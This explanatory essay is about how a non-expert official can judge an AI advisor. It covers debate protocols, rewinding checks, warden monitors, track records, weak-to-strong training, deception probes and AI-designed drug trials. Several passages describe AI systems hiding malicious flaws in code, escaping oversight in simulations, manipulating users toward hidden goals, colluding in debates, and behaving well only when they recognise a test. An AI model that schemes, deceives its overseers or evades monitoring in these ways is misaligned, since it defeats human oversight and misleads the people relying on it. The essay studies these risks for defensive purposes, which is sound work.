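"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how a difference in general ability affects the chance of success in four games between AI models of different strengths. In one, a weak model judged a debate. In another, it looked for a malicious flaw that a stronger model had hidden in a program. The other two were Mafia, a party game about finding a secret enemy, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from a company. The paper uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a gap of 400 points gives the weaker player a 1 in 11 chance of winning.

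In the main debate test, better judges were right more often, while better debaters had almost no effect. The program game was more worrying because stronger models succeeded more often and better overseers helped little. The stronger models succeeded more often because they were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, not because they hid their flaws better.

One way to deal with a large gap in ability is to have a trusted system check a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so each extra stage adds a chance of failure. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for a total gap of 400 points in general ability. With that number, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden flaws in programs and 9.4% for the simulated escape. The chances were lower for stronger systems.

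Debate looks best, but random guessing would also get half of all two-answer questions right. These estimates come from lines fitted to a few artificial games, so the exact percentages would probably not hold for a drought plan.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A debate works only if the honest side can find the false part of the argument. Suppose the advisor claims a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the opponent knows the claim is false. The advisor then splits its claim into two parts, saying there is no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half.

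The opponent can tell that one part is false, but it can't identify which without narrowing down the factor, and nobody can do that in practice for numbers of this size. If it guesses at 20 successive splits, its chance of choosing the false part every time is less than one in a million. It will almost certainly end up attacking a true statement, and the judge will rule for the advisor.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In this example, the opponent would win if the rules let it present its test. Against a long argument about groundwater, it might have no test, only a well-founded belief that the conclusion is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020. The 2023 versions of debate avoid it by making the advisor write out its whole argument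 in steps that a person could judge, which gives up much of the saving in effort that made debate attractive.

The newer protocol, first published in 2025, gives the two systems different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
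4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a question that a person can answer.

In the example of the 2,000-digit number, the estimator can give each half a 50% chance of containing no factor. The prover can't show that either figure is too low unless it knows where the factor is, so its argument fails. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, as long as it gives probabilities that the prover can't reliably correct.

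Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. An argument with 100 independent steps that must all hold is unstable, because if the estimator gives each step a 99% chance instead of 100%, the chance that they all hold falls to 37%. The same change would hardly affect an argument that needs only 60 of 100 tests to succeed.

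The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. If the official used it, she might reject a good plan whose only known justification was a long chain of steps. The guarantee also assumes that the players are idealised and that people answer the final questions correctly. The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the current authors found and corrected.

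### Asking one system without letting it remember

Every form of debate needs at least one debater to argue for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) object in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any of the systems is honest. Their protocol uses a single system, which the evaluator need not trust, and relies on being able to save that system's state and restore it later. The evaluator can ask a question, restore the saved state, and then ask another question, which the system answers with no memory of the first.

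The protocol applies to conclusions that can be calculated from many separate human judgements. For example, a company's records might raise thousands of small questions about whether particular payments were legal. The AI system settles on an answer to each question and claims that these answers lead to its conclusion. A program checks the calculation by asking the system for small pieces of it. Before each request, the program restores the system to the same saved state so that it can't adapt one answer to fit another. People then judge a random sample of the questions, and the program compares their judgements with the system's answers.

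A small sample is enough only if the conclusion is robust, meaning it would hold even if some fraction ε of the answers were wrong. The system can then support a false conclusion only by answering more than that fraction of the questions wrongly. The number of human judgements needed is proportional to 1/ε and does not depend on how many questions there are. If a conclusion would hold with 1% of the answers wrong, checking 299 random questions gives at least a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion. If it would hold with 30% wrong, nine questions are enough.

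In a test by Guan and colleagues, the checking program needed a median of about 76 judgements, even when the full calculation would have used 67 million. An image classifier supplied the judgements, so the test is weak evidence of how the protocol would work with people. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the evaluator doesn't reset. The protocol also treats human judgement as the definition of the right answer, so it can't correct a mistake that people would make, a limit that Zhang and colleagues observe in similar protocols.

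The official would need control of the computer that runs her advisor. Even then, much of the drought plan isn't robust in this sense, because one wrong answer about clause 7 could break the budget.

### A warden that watches the conversation

The official will probably spend more time talking to her advisor than judging formal debates. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tests a second AI system, called a warden, that reads such a conversation and privately warns the person about manipulation. The warden can't see the advisor's hidden reasoning or block its messages.

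In one study, 120 people made decisions with an AI system's help, such as whom to hire or where to invest. In half of the conversations, the system had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden, and 30.4% of the time when a warden, a weaker AI model, watched it for manipulation. In simulations with AI models in place of people, the hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. Protecting people from manipulation may therefore take less ability than advising them.

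Wardens also made people distrust honest help. When the advisor had no hidden goal, people made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often if they had a warden. In the hiring task, the warden often misread an ordinary comparison of two candidates as an attempt to steer the choice.

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how often advisors have hidden goals. A warden prevented 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with a manipulator, but led to about 9 fewer good decisions per 100 conversations with an honest advisor. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a warden does more good than harm only if more than about 20% of advisors are manipulators. If being manipulated is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 2%. An official deciding on a region's water supply therefore has a stronger case for using a warden than someone choosing a restaurant.

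### Critics that miss what the advisor misses

All of these arrangements need some system to notice that something is wrong. If the critic and the advisor both learned from studies that overestimate how fast the valley's groundwater refills, the critic will miss this error in the groundwater chapter. AI judges also tend to favour their own text, according to research cited by Zhang and colleagues, and Greenblatt has seen AI reviewers accept another system's misleading claims that it had finished its work.

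Defenders of debate can reply that Khan and colleagues got their best results when two copies of the same model argued against each other. Giving the copies opposite sides was enough to make them look for each other's mistakes. This is a good answer to the worry that similar systems will agree by default, but it doesn't help if neither copy knows the relevant fact. In the story experiments, both debaters could always read a text that contained the answer. Those experiments counted correct verdicts and did not measure how often both sides missed the same flaw.

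The official can reduce the risk by using a critic from a different developer, or by giving the critic well records that the advisor never saw. She can also use Leike's test. If her staff plant 20 mistakes in a copy of the plan and the critic finds 16, it catches about 80% of mistakes of that kind. If it also finds eight real mistakes, there are probably about ten in total, two of them still undetected. But the advisor missed the real mistakes in its own work, and a similar critic may find them harder to spot than the planted ones, so the estimate of two is likely to be too low.

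Debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues left this out of their experiments. Irving and colleagues rely on the rule that one side's gain is the other's loss, which removes the motive to cooperate within a single debate. That rule may not stop two systems from cooperating if adopting the plan serves a goal each has outside the debate. The official could keep the critic from communicating with the advisor outside the debate, and spend some of her time on checks that don't depend on an AI system being honest, such as random questions about the repair schedule.

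### When the last step is a matter of opinion

The official could settle the budget debate because the contract stated the price of electricity. If the contract ran out after year 5, the last disputed question would be whether electricity will cost 14p or 18.8p in years 6 to 10, and energy economists might disagree about that. The two systems would have reduced a long argument to a short question, but the official still couldn't answer it.

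In some fields, such as the AI safety research in Baig and colleagues' study, neither experts nor AI judges may be able to settle most questions reliably. If qualified judges would give opposite answers to a debate's final question, the result depends on who is judging. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on political and ethical questions. They also worry that a debater could win by persuading the judge to accept a framing of the question that goes against the judge's own interests.

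Leike proposes that AI systems should do the intellectual work of evaluation and leave people to express their preferences. This suits decisions such as how to divide the burden between the towns and the valley, where the councillors' values should decide, but not predictions such as the future price of electricity, which preferences can't settle.

Even so, the official has learned from the debate that £24 million, and whether the plan stays within the borrowing limit, depend on one forecast. She can ask her staff to work out what the authority would have to cut if the price rose to 18.8p. She can also ask the supplier what it would charge to fix the price for the last five years.

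## Judging the advisor when the proposal cannot be judged

Nobody at the authority can work out what electricity will cost in years 6 to 10, but the official can still ask whose forecast deserves more trust, as she would if two human economists disagreed. This is process-focused evaluation, and philosophers studied the human version long before AI advisors existed.

### Why deferring to an expert can be rational

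In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asked how people can reasonably believe things for which they have no evidence of their own. He believed relativity was correct, for example, although he couldn't follow the mathematics. He answered that a person has good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think someone else has good reason to believe it. Her reasons are about the expert. She may know, for instance, that the expert has done the necessary research.

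Hardwig also argues that a layperson who accepts someone as the expert can't rationally overrule them. The layperson can raise an objection, but only the expert can tell whether it is a good one. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. Even experts depend on each other like this. Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it.

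As an important exception, he allows a layperson to refuse to defer if the expert is lying, stands to gain from the answer, won't admit a mistake, or is protecting colleagues. These suspicions matter less between experts, who can test one another's arguments and so detect a colleague's bias. The official can't test the groundwater chapter, so she needs to know much more about its source than a fellow expert would.

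The argument is harder to apply to an AI advisor. The official knows that her hydrologist trained for years and measured the wells himself, but she doesn't know what the AI system did to estimate how fast the groundwater refills. Hardwig points out that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. If the system repeated a figure from an old report that nobody had checked, nobody in the chain has the evidence.

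### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the two experts' arguments, appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, their track records, and the agreement of other experts. All five are less useful for judging an AI advisor, though to different degrees.

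#### Arguments

A novice usually can't judge an expert's technical premises. But she may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without having more expertise.

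The official can learn even less from an AI system's fluency, but an objection the system fails to answer still counts against it. That evidence is only as good as the objections, which is one reason to use a capable critic.

How an explanation affects people also depends on what they already know. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who were unsure whether they could solve a problem were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation. People who had no idea how to solve it did much better with several kinds of explanation than with the answer alone. The official's staff are probably like the first group, because they know some hydrology but not enough to redo the chapter.

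#### Agreement

Ten experts who agree seem more convincing than one, but Goldman shows that the other nine may add nothing. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. The weight of their agreement as evidence is

[P(X believes H if H is true) / P(X believes H if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X if H is false)].

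The second ratio measures the evidence Y adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio is 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence. This can happen even if Y sometimes disagrees with X.

Suppose the advisor would endorse the 14p electricity forecast 80% of the time if it were right, and 20% of the time if it were wrong. An official who started at even odds should become 80% confident when the advisor endorses it. What she should think after a second system agrees depends on how the two systems' mistakes are related:

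| Second system | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Her confidence after both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally accurate system with independent mistakes | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| A different system with similar training data | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| A copy of the first system | 95% | 95% | 80% |

These figures are invented, but she could estimate the real ones by giving both systems questions with known answers and counting how often the second repeats the first one's mistakes. She would need questions hard enough for the first system to get a fair number wrong.

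Copies of the same system are more useful when they disagree. If she asks it ten times and gets 14p six times and 18.8p four times, at least four of the answers are wrong, so she knows not to rely on any of them.

Shared assumptions can undermine a larger body of evidence in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each provide evidence that a new AI system is safe. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave, they could all be wrong. A reader who treated them as independent would be far too confident, even if she found no mistake in any of them.

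#### Credentials

Goldman regards a degree or a professional licence as a form of agreement, because it shows that established experts were satisfied with someone's knowledge and methods. An employer can also use it to infer abilities the examiners never tested, because people who pass a hydrology exam can usually do other things that hydrologists do. Nobody has comparable experience of a new AI model, which might pass the same exam and then make a mistake that no human graduate would make.

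Goldman also thinks that people trained by proven experts will probably have similar abilities. The official could apply this reasoning to a new model from a developer whose last model did well, but the evidence is weaker if the developer has changed its training methods. An outside audit would be better evidence, especially if the auditors had more access to the system than she does. But she would then depend on the auditors, and Hardwig makes the same point about asking one doctor to recommend another.

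#### Interests and biases

Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice can often find out who paid for a study even if she can't understand it.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that AI systems work without the social and economic pressures that can distort human advice. But their developers do face those pressures, and training may have left a system with a tendency to please. The official should still find out who built the advisor, who wrote its instructions, and whether either would gain from the plan.

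An AI system's biases are in one respect easier to investigate than a person's, because a person would remember being asked the same thing before. She could send the system the same request fifty times in separate conversations, saying in half of them that the council wants to protect the farmers and in the other half that it wants to keep prices low. If the rainfall figures changed with the council's wishes, she would have found a bias. But this test only finds biases that somebody thinks to look for.

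#### Track record

Goldman thinks an expert's past performance may be a novice's best evidence. She doesn't need to know the answers already to judge it because, as he points out, a question can be hard at one time and easy later. Few people could say in the year 2000 whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to tell. If someone keeps making such predictions correctly, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that they know something she doesn't.

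Track record is the source of evidence that carries over best to an AI advisor. A human expert may advise on a few large projects in a decade, whereas the official can put hundreds of questions to an AI system in an afternoon. But the record applies only to the version she tested, so she has to start again when the developer replaces it.

### Whether to replace one's own judgement

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can have the kind of authority Hardwig gives to human experts. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. Majszak and Sartori defend the comparison with human experts against a similar criticism. They say the comparison is meant to show that an AI system can be a source of authority and trust, which doesn't require the system to be an expert. They also say a system might be both a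 scientific instrument and an expert. The official can leave this question open, because she mainly needs to know how often the system is right.

A more practical dispute is what an evaluator should do with her own opinion once she has found a more reliable source. One view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that she should replace her own reasons with the system's answer, because if the system is right more often than she is, mixing in her own judgement could only make her less accurate. Lange prefers to treat the system's answer as one strong reason among others.

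Suppose a question has two possible answers, the advisor is right 90% of the time, the chief hydrologist is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, their answer is right about 95% of the time. When they disagree, the advisor is right about 79% of the time. The official should side with the advisor either way, so preemptionism is correct about which answer to accept. But if she ignored the hydrologist, she would be 90% confident in both cases and would miss the drop to 79%, which is a reason to check the advisor's answer again before she closes two reservoirs.

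Lange lists four conditions for withholding deference:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or of recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The last condition helps with the hydrologist's objection to page 212. The official should probably trust the system if he objects because the conclusion seems odd to him, but she should listen to him if he knows of a cracked pipe that isn't in the authority's records. The first condition is more troublesome, because the system may never have been tested on anything like a ten-year drought. If so, under Lange's rule, she shouldn't defer to the system on the question she most wants answered.

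### Building a track record

People don't reliably form an accurate view of an advisor just by using it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports experiments in which people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI system. The system consistently argued for the right answers with some participants and for the wrong answers with others. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to rely on the accurate system 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate system persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

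Participants also tended to trust the system from the start, and their trust fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In the last experiment they trusted AI advisors more than human ones, 83% to 65%. The official's staff may therefore have little idea how reliable the system is, even after a year of working with it, unless somebody has been checking its answers and telling them the results.

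#### Questions with known answers

The quickest way to get this feedback is to plant questions whose answers the authority already knows. Staff could take old cases from the archive, remove the outcomes, and ask the system what happened or what the engineers should have done. They should write down the correct answers first, so that a persuasive reply can't change the marking. The cases must also be unpublished, or the system may have seen the answers in training.

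Suppose the staff plant 60 questions and the advisor gets 57 right. Its observed accuracy is 95%, but the sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99%. Splitting the questions by type gives a less comfortable picture:

| Type of question | Asked | Right | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | 30 | 30 | 88% to 100% |
| Single dry summers | 20 | 19 | 75% to nearly 100% |
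| Shortages lasting several years | 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |

The drought plan belongs with the last group. The overall figure of 95% is high mainly because half the questions were about maintenance, so the official would be wrong to apply it to the plan.

She also has to allow for small error rates compounding across the plan. If the plan works only when 12 independent judgements are all right, its chance of working is 54% when each judgement is 95% likely to be right, and 7% when each is 80% likely.

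Planted questions are a poor test for rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes a certain kind of serious mistake less than once in 1,000 answers, her staff would need about 3,000 answers without such a mistake, and the archive doesn't contain that many droughts.

#### Forecasts that have come due

The staff can also ask the advisor for forecasts and wait to see whether they come true. Nobody knows the answers when the advisor replies, so it can't have learned them in training.

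A forecast usually comes with a probability, and one way to grade it is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the advisor gave an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An advisor that gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The staff should also compare the probabilities with how often the events happened. If the advisor gave 20 independent events a 90% chance each and only 12 happened, it is far too confident.

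An advisor's forecasting record can look larger than it is. If the advisor predicts the levels of 50 wells and the winter turns out wet, all 50 predictions may succeed or fail together, so the staff have tested it on little more than one winter. Most of the forecasts that come due before the vote will also be short-term, and an advisor that is excellent at predicting next month's reservoir levels could still be poor at predicting how a valley changes over ten years.

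#### Research finished after the system's training

For research proposals, Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the system on projects that people completed after its training data ends. Evaluators would give the system a project's notes, code and intermediate results, ask it to continue, and compare its work with that of human researchers. The system would have to make the same uncertain judgements as the researchers, but the evaluators would know how the project turned out. They would also have to block the system's internet access so that it could not look up the result.

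Using an older, weaker model gives evaluators more finished projects to choose from. But every kind of record is limited to questions that somebody has settled, and these are probably easier to settle than the ones evaluators most need help with.

### From questions people can mark to questions they can't

An advisor's record is useful only if its performance on the recorded questions carries over to other questions. Carlsmith describes a way to test this. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not level 3. They train an AI system on level 1 only, then test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it would also do well on level 3.

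For the water authority, level 1 might be forecasts for the next month, level 2 forecasts for the next year, and level 3 forecasts for the next ten years. The staff can check the first two against old records. If a system trained on monthly forecasts also predicts whole years well, that counts in favour of its ten-year forecast.

The inference fails if the step from level 2 to level 3 involves something new. The advisor can treat the number of farms in the valley as fixed over one year, but over ten years families may sell their farms, and the advisor's success with rainfall is not evidence that it can predict those sales.

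It also fails if the system has learned from marking to give answers that the markers will accept, rather than true ones. Where the markers can recognise the truth, such a system behaves just like a truthful one, so both get the same results at levels 1 and 2. They differ only at level 3, where nobody can mark the answers. More questions at the first two levels won't tell them apart. It might help to ask questions on which the markers are likely to be wrong but somebody else knows the answer.

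Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this kind of evidence. He thinks that if the system isn't scheming, studying its behaviour could be extremely powerful even without much ability to see inside it. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that people can't directly measure how well performance carries over to a task they can't evaluate. They think the way forward is either to develop a theory that predicts when performance carries over or to get better at evaluating the hard task.

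#### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related question, which is whether a strong system can learn a task well from a teacher that is often wrong. They used a weak AI model to stand in for human teachers. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained the weak model on correct answers and measured its accuracy.
2. The weak model answered new questions, getting some of them wrong.
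3. They trained a strong model on the weak model's answers.
4. They trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

They called their measure the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 81%, and the strong model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 70%. A student that copied all its teacher's mistakes would also score 60% and recover none of them.

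The students usually did better than their teachers. GPT-4, taught by a model about as capable as GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when the training method encouraged it to trust its own answers over the teacher's where they disagreed. Students recovered much less of the gap between their teachers' performance and their own full ability when they had to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer. That task is closer to judging a proposal than the others are.

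Researchers need correct answers to calculate the measure, so they can't use it on the tasks that worry them most. A strong model may also find human mistakes easier to imitate than a weak model's, because it has read so much human writing. Bowkis and colleagues note that AI agents have since begun to search for methods that raise this score. They expect agents eventually to devise their own measures, and warn that a flaw in one would spread to all the research that relied on it. They think researchers have so far made minimal progress on getting systems to reliably do fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

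### Finding out what the advisor is trying to do

An evaluator can't use behaviour alone to distinguish a system that aims at the truth from one that aims at approval if both have given the same answers so far. Tools that showed what a system was trying to do could make this possible. Carlsmith describes the extreme case, in which people can't evaluate an advisor's work at all but can tell that it is trying as hard as it can to produce what they want. Weaker tools would also help if they could rule out certain kinds of deception.

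The simplest method is to read the reasoning that many systems write out before they answer. If the advisor's reasoning includes a plan to hide the cost of pumping, the official doesn't need to understand groundwater to know something is wrong. Another method is to use a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in the numbers inside a model as it works. Researchers might train one on examples of honest and dishonest answers, then run it while the model answers new questions.

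In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues wrote that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. They warn that methods which work on these models may fail on systems more capable than people. Some misbehaviour in current models may also have gone uncaught. As of 2026, these methods can therefore provide evidence that an advisor has a bad aim, but a clean result doesn't establish that its aim is good.

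The value of a clean result depends on what share of deceptive systems the tool catches. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that her advisor is hiding something, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of honest systems. If it catches 80% of deceptive ones, a clean result should lower her estimate to about 2%. If it catches only 20%, her estimate should fall only to about 9%.

Researchers can measure the catch rate by deliberately training models to have hidden aims and counting how often the tool finds them. A model that acquired its aim by accident might hide it differently, so the catch rate for such models could be lower. Carlsmith adds that some systems might be able to manipulate their own internal states, which would make even tools that inspect those states less reliable.

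A sincere advisor can be wrong. If the official knew that the system was doing its best, she could set aside Hardwig's worries about lying and self-interest, but she would still need the track record to find out whether its best was good enough.

### An advisor that recognises tests

The most serious objection to relying on a record is that an advisor might behave well only when it believes someone is checking. Both a system with a hidden aim and an honest one would answer the planted questions correctly. If both are certain to get perfect marks, the official cannot use the marks to tell which one she has, however many questions she adds.

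An advisor may recognise a test from clues that people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues mention that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle features, so a planted question might stand out because the official's economist wrote it, when real requests come from engineers. This matters even if the advisor has no hidden aim, because a system trained on marked exercises may have learned to be careful with anything that resembles one.

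Instead of writing tests, the official can use the system normally and then thoroughly investigate a random sample of its answers. The system cannot tell which answers will be investigated, because the official chooses them only after it has replied. This is expensive, and it works only for answers that somebody can eventually check. An advisor could still behave well on those and badly on the rest.

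Another reply is that an advisor would find it hard to tell tests from real use every time. Suppose a dishonest advisor mistakes 10% of planted questions for real ones and gives bad advice on those. With 29 planted questions, it has about a 95% chance of giving itself away at least once. It could avoid this by giving bad advice only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it. But then it would also have to give good advice in most real cases, which is much of what the official wants from it.

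That reply is weakest for rare, important decisions. An advisor waiting for one opportunity could give honest advice for years without losing anything. The official can disguise a test about pipe maintenance as a real question, but she would struggle to stage a convincing ten-year drought with a council vote on Friday, so the advisor may be able to recognize a real decision by its scale.

Carlsmith accepts that tests of how performance carries over don't work on schemers, and concludes that people need to detect or prevent scheming first. If they can't, he thinks getting useful work from schemers would probably require strong ways of evaluating the work itself, and he finds the prospect frightening. This puts the official in a difficult position, since she turned to the advisor's record because she couldn't evaluate the groundwater chapter.

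The record still helps her detect more ordinary faults. If the advisor got only eight of the ten questions about long shortages right, it probably wasn't trying to impress anyone, and she now knows that it makes mistakes on the kind of question her plan depends on. A perfect score would have ruled out gross incompetence on those questions, but she would have needed other evidence that the advisor was honest.

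## Trying a proposal out and deciding whether to adopt it

The official could also try part of the plan and see what happens. If one town pays the new prices for a year and its water use falls by 8% more than in similar towns, the prices probably work, even if nobody understands why the advisor chose them. But a trial like this needs a fair comparison and enough time, and she has neither before Friday. Medicine has the most experience with this kind of evidence, and doctors have recently begun to collect it on a drug that an AI system helped to find and design.

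### A drug designed with AI

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs. Patients live three to four years on average after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the damage but don't stop it. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to look for a protein that drives the scarring, then to design a molecule that blocks it. The software picked the protein TNIK, and the resulting drug is called rentosertib. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the search for a protein to a drug candidate, which researchers then tested for safety in 78 healthy people.

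The next trial, a phase 2a study published in 2025, was the first to report results in patients. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, researchers randomly assigned 71 people with the disease to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking the drug.

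| Group | Patients | Had any adverse event | Had a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 patients |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 patients |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 patients |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 patients |

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

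Random assignment allows a trial like this to justify using a drug that nobody fully understands. The groups differ only by chance and by what they take, so if one group does better than chance can explain, the drug must be responsible. That argument does not depend on TNIK or on how the software found it, and the drug could work even if the theory about TNIK is wrong.

### What 71 patients left open

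The trial showed that most patients could tolerate the drug for 12 weeks, and the lung results were good enough to justify a larger trial but didn't establish that the drug works. The two groups' lung results differed by about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range from slightly below zero to nearly 250 ml for the true difference. The quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive.

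The safety results are also less clear than some accounts suggest. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a statement from the hospital that led the trial, says that researchers observed no serious safety issues. Yet seven of the 18 patients on 60 mg once a day had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. The trial was too small to show whether the drug was responsible. People with this disease often become seriously ill anyway, and if the drug had no effect, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear by chance about 15% of the time.

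Ziritaxestat, another drug for the same disease, shows how misleading an early result can be. In a 12-week trial with 23 patients, lung capacity rose by 25 ml with the drug and fell by 70 ml with placebo, according to *Advances in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis diagnosis and treatment*. That 95 ml difference is close to rentosertib's. Researchers then ran two trials with a total of 1,306 patients, and *Ziritaxestat, a novel autotaxin inhibitor, and lung function in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2023) reports that the drug did not improve lung function. In the larger trial, patients on the higher dose lost 174 ml a year and those on placebo lost 177 ml. In that trial, 9.3% of patients on the higher dose and 8.5% on the lower dose died, compared with 4.7% on placebo. The pattern was weaker in the other trial, where the lower dose had the fewest deaths. An independent committee stopped both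 trials early.

A longer early trial doesn't always prevent this. Pamrevlumab slowed the loss of lung capacity by about 70% over 48 weeks in its phase 2 trial, but failed in phase 3.

Rentosertib may still succeed, but good results from a few dozen patients are weak evidence that a drug works, and there is no sign that AI-designed drugs are an exception. Rentosertib's developers noted that drugs discovered with AI have generally failed in phase 2 about as often as other drugs.

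In September 2026, doctors gave rentosertib to the first patient in a phase 3 trial. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). In a later statement from Insilico Medicine (2026), the trial's leader, Zuojun Xu, estimated that approval would take three to four years from the start of phase 3 if all went well. The AI system shortened the search for a drug, but testing takes as long as it would for any other drug because researchers still have to wait to see how quickly patients' lungs decline.

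### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the drought plan includes a new pressure valve for every household, and that a household loses its water if its valve fails. The authority installs 300 valves and none fails in the first year. The true failure rate could still be high enough to matter.

Let p be the chance that a valve fails during the year. If the valves fail independently, the chance that n valves all work is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

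(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the upper bound is 1%. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the authority would need about 30,000 clean trials. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The same rule shows that a small drug trial can reveal little about rare side effects. If none of the 54 patients who took rentosertib had suffered a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 5.6%.

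The rule works for events that would hardly ever happen without what is being tested. It doesn't work for deaths from lung disease, because some patients die whatever they take. Researchers have to compare two death rates instead. Suppose a drug doubles the death rate over a year from 5% to 10%, roughly the difference in the larger ziritaxestat trial. Researchers would need about 430 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this. If they split 320 patients evenly into groups of 160, the chance would be only about 40%. A trial large enough to show a drug's benefit can therefore be too small to show a serious harm.

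The valves' results may not be independent, just as the forecasts for 50 wells in one wet winter were not. If all the valves run a program that fails in the first hard frost, the authority would learn more from testing 50 valves in each of six places with different weather than from testing 300 in one town.

### When a trial gives the wrong answer

Some harms appear only after a trial has ended. Bexotegrast is also a treatment for pulmonary fibrosis. In an early trial lasting at least 12 weeks, 62 of 89 patients on the drug had adverse events, almost the same proportion as the 21 of 31 on placebo. In a larger and longer trial, the drug slowed the loss of lung capacity, but patients who took it had more adverse events related to the disease itself. Fierce Biotech's *Pliant ends lung disease program after assessing rise in adverse events* reports that the company ended the programme. Anyone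 who had looked only at lung capacity would have called the drug a success. The official faces the same risk if she tries the new crops for one year and measures only how much river water the valley uses, because the farmers might be making up the difference from an aquifer that takes eight years to run low.

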